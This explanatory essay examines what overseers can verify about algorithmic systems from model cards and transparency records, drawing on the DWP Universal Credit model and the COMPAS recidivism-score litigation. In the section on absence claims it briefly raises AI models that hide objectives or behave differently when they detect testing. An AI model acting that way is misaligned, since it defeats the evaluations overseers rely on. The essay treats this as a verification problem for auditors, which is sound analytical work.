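# What regulators can verify about AI behaviour from functional descriptions alone

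## What a functional description contains and how its claims can be checked

A functional description of an AI system is a document in which the developer, or the agency that runs the system, explains what it does without handing over its code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds). AI companies publish "model cards" and longer "system cards" with their models, and British government departments fill in a standard form for the algorithms they use on the public. These documents let an overseer learn something about a system without examining its internal workings, and they let the developer keep its secrets. How much the overseer learns about the system's behaviour depends on the kind of claim the developer makes and on what else the overseer can look at.

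### The three parts

A functional description contains a purpose statement, a list of data categories and a risk summary. The purpose statement covers what the system is for, who should use it and within what limits. The data categories are the kinds of data that the developer built the system on and that it takes as input, without the data themselves. The risk summary is the developer's account of the dangers it looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose. The British form has had roughly this structure from the start. *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), a post on the government's Data in government blog, included a description of the tool, information on its data, and a list of risks and mitigations among the things a department must supply.

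Take an invented example. A city's housing office screens benefit claims with a model and publishes this:

- *Purpose.* The model ranks new housing-benefit claims by risk of fraud, so that caseworkers can check the riskiest first. It never refuses a claim.
- *Data.* We trained it on five years of past claims and their outcomes. It uses income, rent, household size and address history. It does not use nationality.
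- *Risks.* We tested for unfair treatment of different age groups and found no significant concerns. A caseworker reviews every claim that the model flags.

Even if all of this is true, it leaves many questions unanswered. The purpose statement describes what the office wants from the model. But if the "outcomes" in the training data are caseworkers' past decisions, the model has learned to predict which claims caseworkers reject, and that differs from fraud wherever they made mistakes or did not investigate. The data categories don't show how much each input counts, or whether the model can still identify recent immigrants from their short address histories. A reader cannot tell from the risk summary how many cases the office tested, how large a difference it would have called significant, or whether it looked at any groups other than age groups.

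Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The official guidance on the British form, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), asks only for general information, so that suppliers need not worry about their intellectual property. It also warns departments that too much detail about a fraud detector could help people avoid triggering it. According to the guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the facts.

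A functional description can leave out a lot about a model. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. In its December 2025 record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP gives the model's purpose, describes its input as "real-time UC claim data" and reports that it is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control sample. DWP withholds seventeen fields, including the model's architecture and nearly everything about the data behind it.

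### Kinds of access

A published description is the least access an overseer can have. The table lists the other kinds of access, ordered roughly by how reluctant developers are to grant them, from least to most.

| Kind of access | What the overseer receives | What it could settle about the housing model |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The functional description | What the office claims, and who answers for it |
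| Confidential file | Fuller documents, under a duty of secrecy | How the office ran its age test, and the results |
| Outcome records | Data on what the system decided and what happened afterwards | Whether it flags older people more often, and whether those flags hold up |
| Query access | Permission to give the system inputs and observe its outputs | Whether a new address alone changes a claim's rank |
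| Activity logs | Stored records of the system's actions, outputs and visible reasoning | How it ranked particular claims on a particular day |
| Code | The program | Which fields reach the model |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Whose claims the office had investigated in the past |
| Weights | The model's learned numbers | How it combines its inputs |

Much of the current vocabulary for access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The paper takes the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only query a system and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can see everything inside the system, including the weights, and can retrain it. Grey-box access lies between the two. The paper adds its own category, outside-the-box access, for information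 about how a developer built and deployed the system, such as documentation, code, training data and internal test results.

In these terms, query access is black-box and access to the weights is white-box. Most of the other entries in the table are outside-the-box access. Activity logs fall between black-box and outside-the-box, because an auditor learns much the same from a log of outputs as from a query. A functional description is the most limited form of outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor learns less from a model card than from full documentation of training and testing.

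The table does not rank the kinds of access by usefulness. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that code alone can mislead. A reader may miss that a model uses a neutral-looking variable as a stand-in for race, or may be alarmed by a race variable that the developer included to correct a bias in the training data. In both cases, plain outcome records would often be better evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as a separate dimension, alongside access to the model and information about it. They note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to examine Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

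### Five types of claim

Claims about *purpose and scope* are the easiest to make truthfully. They concern what people intend and what they have told users to do, so an overseer can check them against contracts, manuals and the caseworkers' habits. They contain little information about how the system behaves.

Anyone with the code and the data feed can usually settle claims about *inputs*, but outsiders find them harder to check. After reports that DWP's model might treat some nationalities worse, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, asked the department whether nationality was a risk factor. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it had to hold talks over classified material, including a site visit, to get assurance that neither nationality nor anything similar was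 a factor.

Even a true claim about a model's inputs can mislead readers about its behaviour. In July 2025 the department had published a fairness assessment of the same model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), based on a year of outcome records. The model had referred non-UK nationals for checks 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and caseworkers then refused payment at about the same rate in both groups. A model that does not use nationality can still treat nationalities differently in this way, because other details of a benefit claim can correlate with nationality.

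Claims about *measured performance*, such as "three times as effective", are meaningful only if they come with a definition of success, a comparison group and a time period. An overseer with outcome records can recompute the figures.

*Process* claims state that somebody did something, such as running a test, holding a review or putting a human in the loop. They can be true even if the test was weak. Dated records and interviews can confirm that the activity took place, and a stricter auditor can repeat part of it. Without that kind of access, assurance reaches only "policy intent rather than effectiveness", according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

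*Absence* claims state that a system lacks some property, such as bias against older people or a hidden objective. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but passing tests cannot prove it. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor adds assumptions. Even with generous assumptions, a tester who tries 3,000 randomly chosen cases and sees no failure can be only 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A system that handles a million cases a day could stay under that limit and still fail hundreds of times daily. The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

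Some of these claims are alignment-relevant, meaning that they concern what a system pursues or how it will act, including when it is unsupervised or under pressure. Claims that a system has no hidden objectives are alignment-relevant. So are performance figures when a developer uses them to predict behaviour outside the test ("it refused 99% of harmful requests, so it is safe to release"). Purpose statements report what the developer wants from the system, though they can be mistaken for claims about what the system pursues. In the housing example, the office wants to find fraud, but the model has learned to predict rejections. Claims about inputs and process are at most supporting evidence. The distinction matters because alignment-relevant claims cover situations that have not arisen yet, and the developer may not know whether they are true.

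### What an overseer can do with the document alone

An overseer who has only the text can check whether it is complete by comparing it with a list of required items. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies this way on 100 disclosure items. The average was about 40; IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. None of the companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and without that a reader cannot tell whether a good test result reflects skill or memorisation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

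A functional description can pass a checklist because every section is filled in, yet contain little information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that safety sections often consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer tested the model or what went wrong.

The overseer can also check whether the text is internally consistent. DWP's "three times" is based on a figure of 2.9. According to the fairness assessment, this figure compares the fraud rate among requests that the model marks as high risk with the rate in a control sample, which DWP builds by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half and half, the high-risk rate could be at most twice the sample's rate, because half the sample would be high-risk requests. So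 either the phrase means something else (most likely that DWP drew the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results) or the figure is wrong. The overseer can't tell which from the text and has to ask DWP.

An overseer can next compare the description with court cases, complaints, statistics and other filings by the same developer. The risk summary in DWP's record, for example, reports "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact". An overseer could compare that with the figures for claimants aged 55 to 65. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and the referrals proved right only 0.58 times as often. DWP concluded that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it. It kept the words "minimal concerns" because a person makes every decision and a wrongly flagged claimant typically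 waits one extra day. That judgement is defensible, but someone with these figures could also dispute it, which would not be possible without them.

None of these checks involves examining the system itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and proposes four levels of audit for the most advanced AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors get documents and several weeks of query access, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. An overseer with only documents can verify less than these auditors can, and the paper warns that even an audit at this level cannot detect gaps between documentation and actual practice.

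The fourth option is to hold the developer liable if the description turns out to be false. Unlike the other three, it works before anyone checks anything, by changing what developers are willing to write.

### How much a statement should move an overseer

The value of a description as evidence can be put in numbers. Let the overseer start with some degree of belief that a claim is true and express it as odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. After reading the description, the overseer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

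P(description | claim true) / P(description | claim false)

The numerator is how often a developer would write this text if the claim were true, and the denominator is how often they would write it if the claim were false. In an invented example, the text appears in 98% of true cases and 90% of false ones. The ratio is then 1.09, which raises the odds from 4 to about 4.36 and the overseer's belief from 80% to about 81%. If the overseer instead uses a test that systems pass in 95% of true cases and 20% of false ones, the ratio is 4.75, the odds rise to 19, and belief rises to 95%.

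Descriptions differ in strength as evidence mostly because of the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a developer would have written the same description if its claim were false. A long, careful document is strong evidence only if a developer making a false claim would have struggled to write it. The statement "May generate harmful content" applies to every model released, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

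Penalties for false statements can reduce the lower term of the ratio, which is the rate at which developers whose claim is false still write it. Suppose the 90% is the average of two equally large groups of these developers. One group believes the claim and writes it 98% of the time, as developers with true claims do, while the other knows it is false and writes it 82% of the time. If a new law with real penalties cuts the second group's rate to 10%, the average drops to 54%, the ratio rises to 1.8, and the same text now raises belief in the claim from 80% to 88%. Under the same law, the text would raise belief to about 98% if all the developers with false claims knew the truth, but the law would have no effect if none of them did.

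A penalty for lying only deters developers from making claims they know to be false. Lawmakers can also penalise carelessness, which gives developers a reason to check their claims, and Casper and colleagues expect documentation duties to make developers more careful in this way. But penalties do little to make a claim such as "this model has no hidden objective" more trustworthy if the developer, like the regulator, has no reliable way to check it.

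Penalties also make omissions informative. Under the law just described, 46% of developers for whom a claim would be false leave it out, against 2% of those for whom it would be true, so its absence should cut belief that it is true from 80% to about 15%. This works only if developers have no accepted excuse for leaving claims out. An exemption that honest and dishonest developers use equally often makes omissions uninformative again. Brundage and colleagues accordingly want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Penalties also have a drawback, since a cautious lawyer can always replace a precise sentence with a vague one that nobody could call false.

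### Trade secrets and the two audiences

Developers' most common excuse is the trade secret. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a trade secret can be any form of business, scientific or technical information, including computer code. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, sets out a three-part test: the information is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret. No office examines or registers trade secrets as it does patents, so a company can claim one without proving it until somebody contests the claim. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, finds that such claims have become easier to make and harder to dispute, and that they now cover source code, algorithms, training materials and data sets.

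Publishing a trade secret destroys it, but a company can disclose one to a regulator bound to secrecy without losing it, and the law has long protected companies that do so. Kilic notes that TRIPS, the main world trade treaty on intellectual property, has a separate provision for data that companies submit to governments. In *Chevron Chemical Company v. Douglas M. Costle* (1981), a pesticide case, the Third Circuit quoted the federal penalties for an official who leaked a company's secrets, which were a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, and loss of office. The court added that the statute did not cover the agency's use of the data for its own purposes. Three years later, in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated trade-secret data held by a regulator as property that the Constitution can protect. Yoo takes this to mean that a government must pay compensation if it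 passes such secrets on to others.

A good reason to keep information from the public therefore does not by itself justify keeping it from a regulator. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) base a disclosure scheme on this difference. People subject to a decision, the general public and commercial competitors would each use different information, so the law can require a company to publish its error rates while showing its code only to regulators. Cofone and Strandburg also propose that courts and regulators treat secrecy claims as rebuttable, because a company could make the same claim to protect an invention or to hide a bad product.

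Confidential disclosure still leaves the public relying on statements it cannot check. The IMA saw classified material about DWP's model but could publish only a "high-level reference" to what it had learned. The public cannot check the IMA's assurance against that material, although the IMA has less reason than DWP to give a false one.

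## The COMPAS recidivism score and its secret formula

American courts, jails and parole boards use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of the most widely used. The company that sells it, equivant (formerly Northpointe), treats the formula as a trade secret. Since 2016, judges, journalists and statisticians have tried to work out how the score behaves without seeing the formula, and they have answered some questions better than others.

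### The Loomis case

The best-known ruling on COMPAS is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis's background with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment rated him high risk on all three scales, which cover the period before trial, reoffending in general ("recidivism") and violent reoffending. The judge cited the score, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed two consecutive sentences totalling six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing among other things that he had a right to a sentence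 based on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a secret formula.

Loomis and the judge had a functional description of COMPAS and Loomis's own results. The description clearly stated the tool's purpose, which was to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The report on Loomis also stated that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Northpointe's guide for practitioners covered the data categories, and explained that the scores depend mostly on criminal history and make limited use of factors that can change, such as substance abuse. Loomis could also read 21 questions about his record with the answers, such as 12 earlier arrests, and his scores, which COMPAS shows as three bars on a scale from one to ten.

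Northpointe withheld how it weighed the answers and turned them into a score, which left basic questions open. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The description was also compatible with both sides' accounts of how the tool used gender. Loomis argued that it treated gender as a risk factor, while the state argued that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender.

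The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers and argue that his scores were wrong, and that the judge had seen nothing that Loomis had not. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court ruled that in future cases a judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or how long the sentence should be, may not treat it as the deciding factor on whether someone can live safely in the community, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

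Checking the answers protects a defendant only against wrong inputs. Loomis could confirm his 12 arrests, but he couldn't find out whether 12 arrests justified a high score. Because the sentence did not depend on the score, the court did not have to decide whether the score was accurate. It wrote that it could not judge the scientific reliability of the studies it cited.

### Five written cautions

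The court also required a five-part written warning on every report that includes a COMPAS assessment. Some parts are more useful to a judge than others.

| Caution | What a judge can do with it |
|---|---|
| The vendor has kept secret how it weighs factors and determines scores | Note that the weights are missing |
| The scores use group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals | Read the score as a statement about similar people |
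| Some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk | Look up the studies, which disagree |
| COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring | Ask whether anyone has since done the study |
| Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing | Compare the intended use with the present one |

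Only the last caution lets judges check something themselves, and it concerns purpose, which was never in dispute. The fourth names a useful check, but somebody else would have to carry it out. None of the five indicates how much to adjust a particular score, or in which direction. The cautions may lower a judge's trust in COMPAS as a whole, but they are the same in every report, so they cannot help anyone tell a sound score from a bad one.

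The cautions also omit a problem that arose in Loomis's case. The sentencing judge said the score "reinforced" what he had already concluded from Loomis's record. But according to Northpointe's guide, the score depends largely on criminal history. If it was mostly based on the same record, it was almost certain to match the judge's conclusion and should not have made him more confident. He would have needed the weights to know how much information the score added.

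In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called her court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem" in the case. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without giving a reason.

### Error rates by race

Regulators can use outcome records to answer some of the questions that the cautions raise. Before 2016, several states had compared COMPAS scores with later arrests, with mixed results. Researchers in California reported in 2007 that they had no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study found in 2010 that the general scale met the usual standard for accuracy but the violence scale did not. New York's 2012 study found the general scale satisfactory.

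The analysis that made COMPAS famous came out in May 2016, seven weeks before the Loomis ruling. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the nonprofit news organisation described how they had used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. They kept the defendants whom the county had scored before trial and could follow 7,214 of them for two years. They counted a person as reoffending after a new arrest that led to a jail booking, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and ProPublica treated everything above that as higher risk. For black and white defendants, the counts were:

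| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had rated as higher risk. It was 44.8% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite error, a low score for someone who went on to reoffend, was more common among white defendants. It affected 47.7% of white defendants who reoffended (461 of 966) and 28.0% of black defendants who did (532 of 1,901).

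ProPublica also used the records to test Northpointe's performance claims. Northpointe had reported that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly 68% of the time. In Broward County the figure was 63.6% using three risk bands and 66.4% using the full ten-point scale. People with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low scores, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's study. The two studies covered different people, so Northpointe's numbers may have been right for its own sample, but a county could not assume they would hold locally.

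Northpointe rejected the accusation of racial bias and used a different definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. ProPublica's own table supports the company on this point. Among defendants with a higher score, 63% of black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) reoffended. This share is called the positive predictive value.

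Both findings can be correct because the two groups had different overall rates of reoffending (base rates). In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people reoffend in group A but only 300 in group B. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend and 200 don't, so it falsely flags 40% of the 500 people who don't reoffend. In group B it flags 300 people, of whom 180 reoffend and 120 don't, so it falsely flags 17% of the 700 people who don't reoffend.

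The general relation, with *p* for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value and FNR for the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, is

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In Broward County, *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor was 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the other two factors had been identical, the false-positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. A vendor can equalise all three measures at once only if base rates are equal or predictions are perfect. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) concludes that the error rates ProPublica reported follow directly from using an instrument with no predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates.

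If a risk summary for COMPAS had said that the developer "tested for racial bias and found none", the claim would therefore have been true under Northpointe's definition of bias and false under ProPublica's. To assess the claim, a reader would have needed to know which measure the developer had used. A reader with the outcome records could have calculated either measure.

Outcome records also contain errors. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off inconsistently and so included too many people who reoffended, which raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changed the predictive values but barely affected the false-positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend. A harder problem to fix is that the records cover arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same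 conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and arrest data alone cannot show how much.

### Reconstructing the formula from outside

According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe told the reporters the basics of its formula the day before publication. It said the formula considered education and employment but did not share the calculations. Without them, ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores to examine how much they differed and why. It reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending.

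That result depends on assumptions about the formula, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, set out to test them. They started from an equation in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. Written with a separate weight *w* for each term, it gives the violent score as

− w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

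If the equation is accurate, every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues lacked most of the questionnaire answers and could not fit the whole equation, so they looked at the lowest score at each age. The people with those scores should have no other risk factors, which means no criminal record and a first arrest at their current age. Their scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

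An extra year of age lowered the COMPAS violent score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The drop was 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, 0.070 from 22 to 34, 0.040 from 34 to 48, and 0.026 after that. These points are on the raw scale, which COMPAS later converts to a score from one to ten.

The method works only if, for most ages, the data include at least one person with the minimum value on every other input. Rudin and colleagues could confirm this for criminal history, but not for education, employment or substance abuse, because they had no answers to those questions. Still, the lower edge was smooth across the whole age range with only a handful of outliers, which would be unlikely if the assumption were badly wrong.

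Northpointe's reply came close to confirming the finding. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the company as saying that the three researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a technical one, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. The researchers answer that the description was an equation, and that practitioners and reporters could easily read it as they had. It is hard to hold a vendor to a description it can later call informal, even one written as a formula.

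The curve also weakens ProPublica's claim about race. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age bands. Race was correlated with age in Broward County, so a model that handles age crudely can attribute some of age's effect to race. When Rudin and colleagues removed the curved age effect from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, adding race hardly improved the predictions. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, an earlier academic reply to ProPublica, also concluded that the reporters had not shown the tool to be biased. These findings don't change the false-positive rates, which ProPublica calculated without assuming anything about the formula.

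Rudin and colleagues could not explain most of the rest of the score. To their surprise, criminal history seemed to matter little. They offered possible reasons: their data might be flawed, the county might count offences differently, the missing questions might account for most of the score, or the county might often have miscalculated scores. Northpointe then told them that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the pattern became somewhat clearer, but not clear enough for them to recover the formula.

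The researchers also found people with long records and very low scores. One man had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, and a violent recidivism score of 1, the lowest possible. A clerk may have entered his record wrongly, or the formula may produce a 1 for someone like him. The researchers could not tell which, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can verify their hypotheses.

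Many critics wrote that COMPAS bases its risk score on 137 questions. In 2018 equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this highly misleading, because most of the questions assess what help a person needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues, who had also used the figure of 137, later put the number of questions used in the violent recidivism score at no more than 26.

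Query access would have settled much of this in an afternoon. Without seeing the code, a tester could have submitted invented questionnaires that differed only in age, from 18 to 70, and compared the scores. Varying only the number of arrests would have shown how much each extra arrest added.

### The weight of age, and one wrong answer

Courts often regard young offenders as less blameworthy, but young offenders are also statistically more likely to reoffend. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) estimated that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS violent score. A judge who does not know this may show leniency because a defendant is 19, then add time because of a high score that is largely due to the defendant's age.

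The figure of 60% is uncertain. Rudin and colleagues object that Stevenson and Slobogin used only linear models and lacked many of the inputs. If young people are also more often unemployed, for example, a model without employment data will attribute part of the effect of unemployment to age. But nobody who has studied the scores from outside doubts that age weighs heavily. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 6.4 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score for violent recidivism, after adjusting for their records. This is still too vague for a judge who wants to correct for youth in a particular case. Rudin and colleagues point out that judges who do not know how much age or criminal history adds to a score can't weigh other facts, such as a drug treatment programme, on the same scale.

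The same gap can prevent people from challenging a score even when they have found a mistake in it. Rudin and colleagues cite cases, documented by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler in 2017, of people whose COMPAS scores were based on wrong data. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, but the parole board turned him down in 2016 after he received a high score. He discovered that his questionnaire contained a wrong answer. He could check his inputs, which the Wisconsin court thought sufficient for Loomis, but he could not show how much the wrong answer had raised his score because the weights were secret. Anyone able to run the program could have corrected that answer and compared the two results.

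Such mistakes are probably common. If 1% of entries were wrong and errors were independent, about three in four of the 137-question questionnaires would contain at least one error. Rudin and colleagues suggest that at this rate almost every questionnaire could contain several, which is too pessimistic. About one questionnaire in four would have an error among the 26 answers that can affect the violent score, which is still a lot for a tool that helps decide who leaves prison.

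### Flores v. Stanford

In 2018 a group of New York prisoners who had received life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles sued the members of the state's parole board, which had refused to release them. The board must consider COMPAS scores and explain any decision to deny release that departs from them. The prisoners claimed that COMPAS sometimes counts youth against a person, and that the board relied on COMPAS without knowing whether it did. They argued that the Constitution entitles people sentenced as juveniles to a real chance of release once they have matured. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. At 26 he had a high score for violent felonies, and the board had turned him down three times.

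The court papers are unusually specific about what the available descriptions could not establish. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Flores v. Stanford*, a ruling of 28 September 2021, Northpointe's earlier disclosures confirmed that age was an input but did not reveal how COMPAS weighed it. In an order of 12 February 2021 the court had therefore required the company to produce two kinds of material:

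- *The norm-group data.* These are records of offenders from several jurisdictions, which Northpointe uses to build its models and to convert raw scores into the results that the board sees. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the data were suitable for people who had committed their crimes as juveniles.
- *The regression models for the general and violent scales.* These show which inputs COMPAS combines and how, and so how youth relates to a high score.

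The order did not cover the program's code, although in some disputes over DNA-matching software, courts have let defence experts examine the code. The models are more useful than the code would be for working out how COMPAS treats age, because they contain the weights.

A court's protective order covered all the material and allowed only eight named lawyers to read it. They could not show it to the prisoners, discuss it with them, file it publicly, or use it outside the case, and they had to return or destroy it at the end. An expert could see it only if Northpointe agreed or the court overruled the company's objection.

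The plaintiffs chose Cynthia Rudin, the lead author of the reconstruction, as their expert, and Northpointe objected. It argued that giving her access would threaten its "very existence", since she had tried to uncover the formula and had said publicly that the company should be put out of business. The judge called some of Rudin's comments troubling but ruled that criticism of a product is not evidence that someone will break a court order. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to keep the material confidential. The lawyers could not understand it without an expert, so withholding it from her would have made the earlier order nearly useless.

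The judge also required Rudin to view the material only on paper, not to copy, scan or "manipulate" it, to destroy her notes afterwards, and not to use what she learned in any other project. These terms suit the regression models, since anyone with the right training can read a list of weights on paper. They suit the norm-group data much less well, because a statistician testing whether a data set is appropriate for juveniles would normally load it into a computer and rerun the models, which the conditions seem to forbid.

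Northpointe also argued that the formula hardly mattered, because every named plaintiff except Delima had a favourable score when the board refused parole. Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* lends this some support. It examined a non-representative sample of 168 parole denials in New York and found that in 85% of them the person had low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest. The judge replied that a formula can wrongly count youth against people even when their overall scores are low, and that the weight given to youth was relevant to the constitutional claim in any case.

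Northpointe had written in its 2020 reply to Rudin and colleagues that every agency using its tools already had full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. The plaintiffs alleged that the parole board knew none of this. Both statements may be true, because an agency can have a right to information that its officials never ask for. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's lawyer could not explain the tool either.

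### When outcome records are enough

The Flores plaintiffs needed the formula because their complaint was about how the score works. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, argues that an auditor usually doesn't need to know how a score works. Her post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe, answers the paper by Casper and colleagues on the limits of black-box access. That paper mainly concerns auditors who send test inputs to a system. O'Neil instead uses all the historical outcome records she can get, which show her how a system treated real people.

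She argues that an auditor should only establish whether something is going wrong, and leave finding the cause to the engineers who will fix it. In her view, an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to look for problems that are profitable or easy to fix. She also thinks most explanations of algorithms are nonsense, and would not care how a system reasoned if it consistently passed a good set of tests for discrimination.

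The COMPAS case supports the view that regulators can check claims about measured performance and the treatment of groups without seeing the formula. ProPublica compared false-positive rates and checked Northpointe's accuracy figures without it, and those results have held up better than ProPublica's conclusions about what drives the scores. An overseer who wants to know whether a county's scores are less accurate for women, or for people under 25, should ask for outcome records first.

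These records are less informative when the score affects who appears in them. If a parole board denies release to high-scoring prisoners, nobody can count the false positives, the prisoners who would not have reoffended. ProPublica had less of this problem because most of the people it followed were free for much of the two years.

Outcome records also cannot settle claims about inputs and weights. ProPublica, Stevenson and Slobogin, and Rudin and colleagues all worked from largely the same Florida data but reached different conclusions about how COMPAS uses age and race. Rodríguez had to prove that his own score was wrong, which records of thousands of people cannot establish.

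The records also describe the past, so even a favourable validation result has to be renewed. COMPAS is still in use, and the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reports on four years of results from a jail in New Mexico. Two Northpointe representatives carried out the jail's previous validation in 2020. The institute writes that such tools need continual revalidation because the people in a jail and the conditions there change over time.

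## DNA-matching and care-budget software opened by courts

The dispute over COMPAS never involved comparing the program itself with Northpointe's description of it. American courts have come closer to such a comparison in cases about software that matches DNA to suspects, sets care budgets for disabled people or scores teachers. The two sides in these cases mostly agreed on the software's purpose and the data it used, but disagreed about whether it calculated what its documents described.

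### How a DNA mixture becomes a number

A crime laboratory compares DNA at a small number of places on the chromosomes, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. If a swab from a gun contains DNA from three people, the laboratory may detect up to six alleles at a locus, with nothing to show which belong together. When there is very little DNA, an allele can go undetected ("drop-out"), or a stray fragment can add one that none of the contributors has ("drop-in"). Analysts used to set many such samples aside as too ambiguous. Probabilistic genotyping software interprets them with a statistical model and reports a likelihood ratio:

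P(evidence | the suspect contributed) / P(evidence | an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and a ratio below 1 supports the defence.

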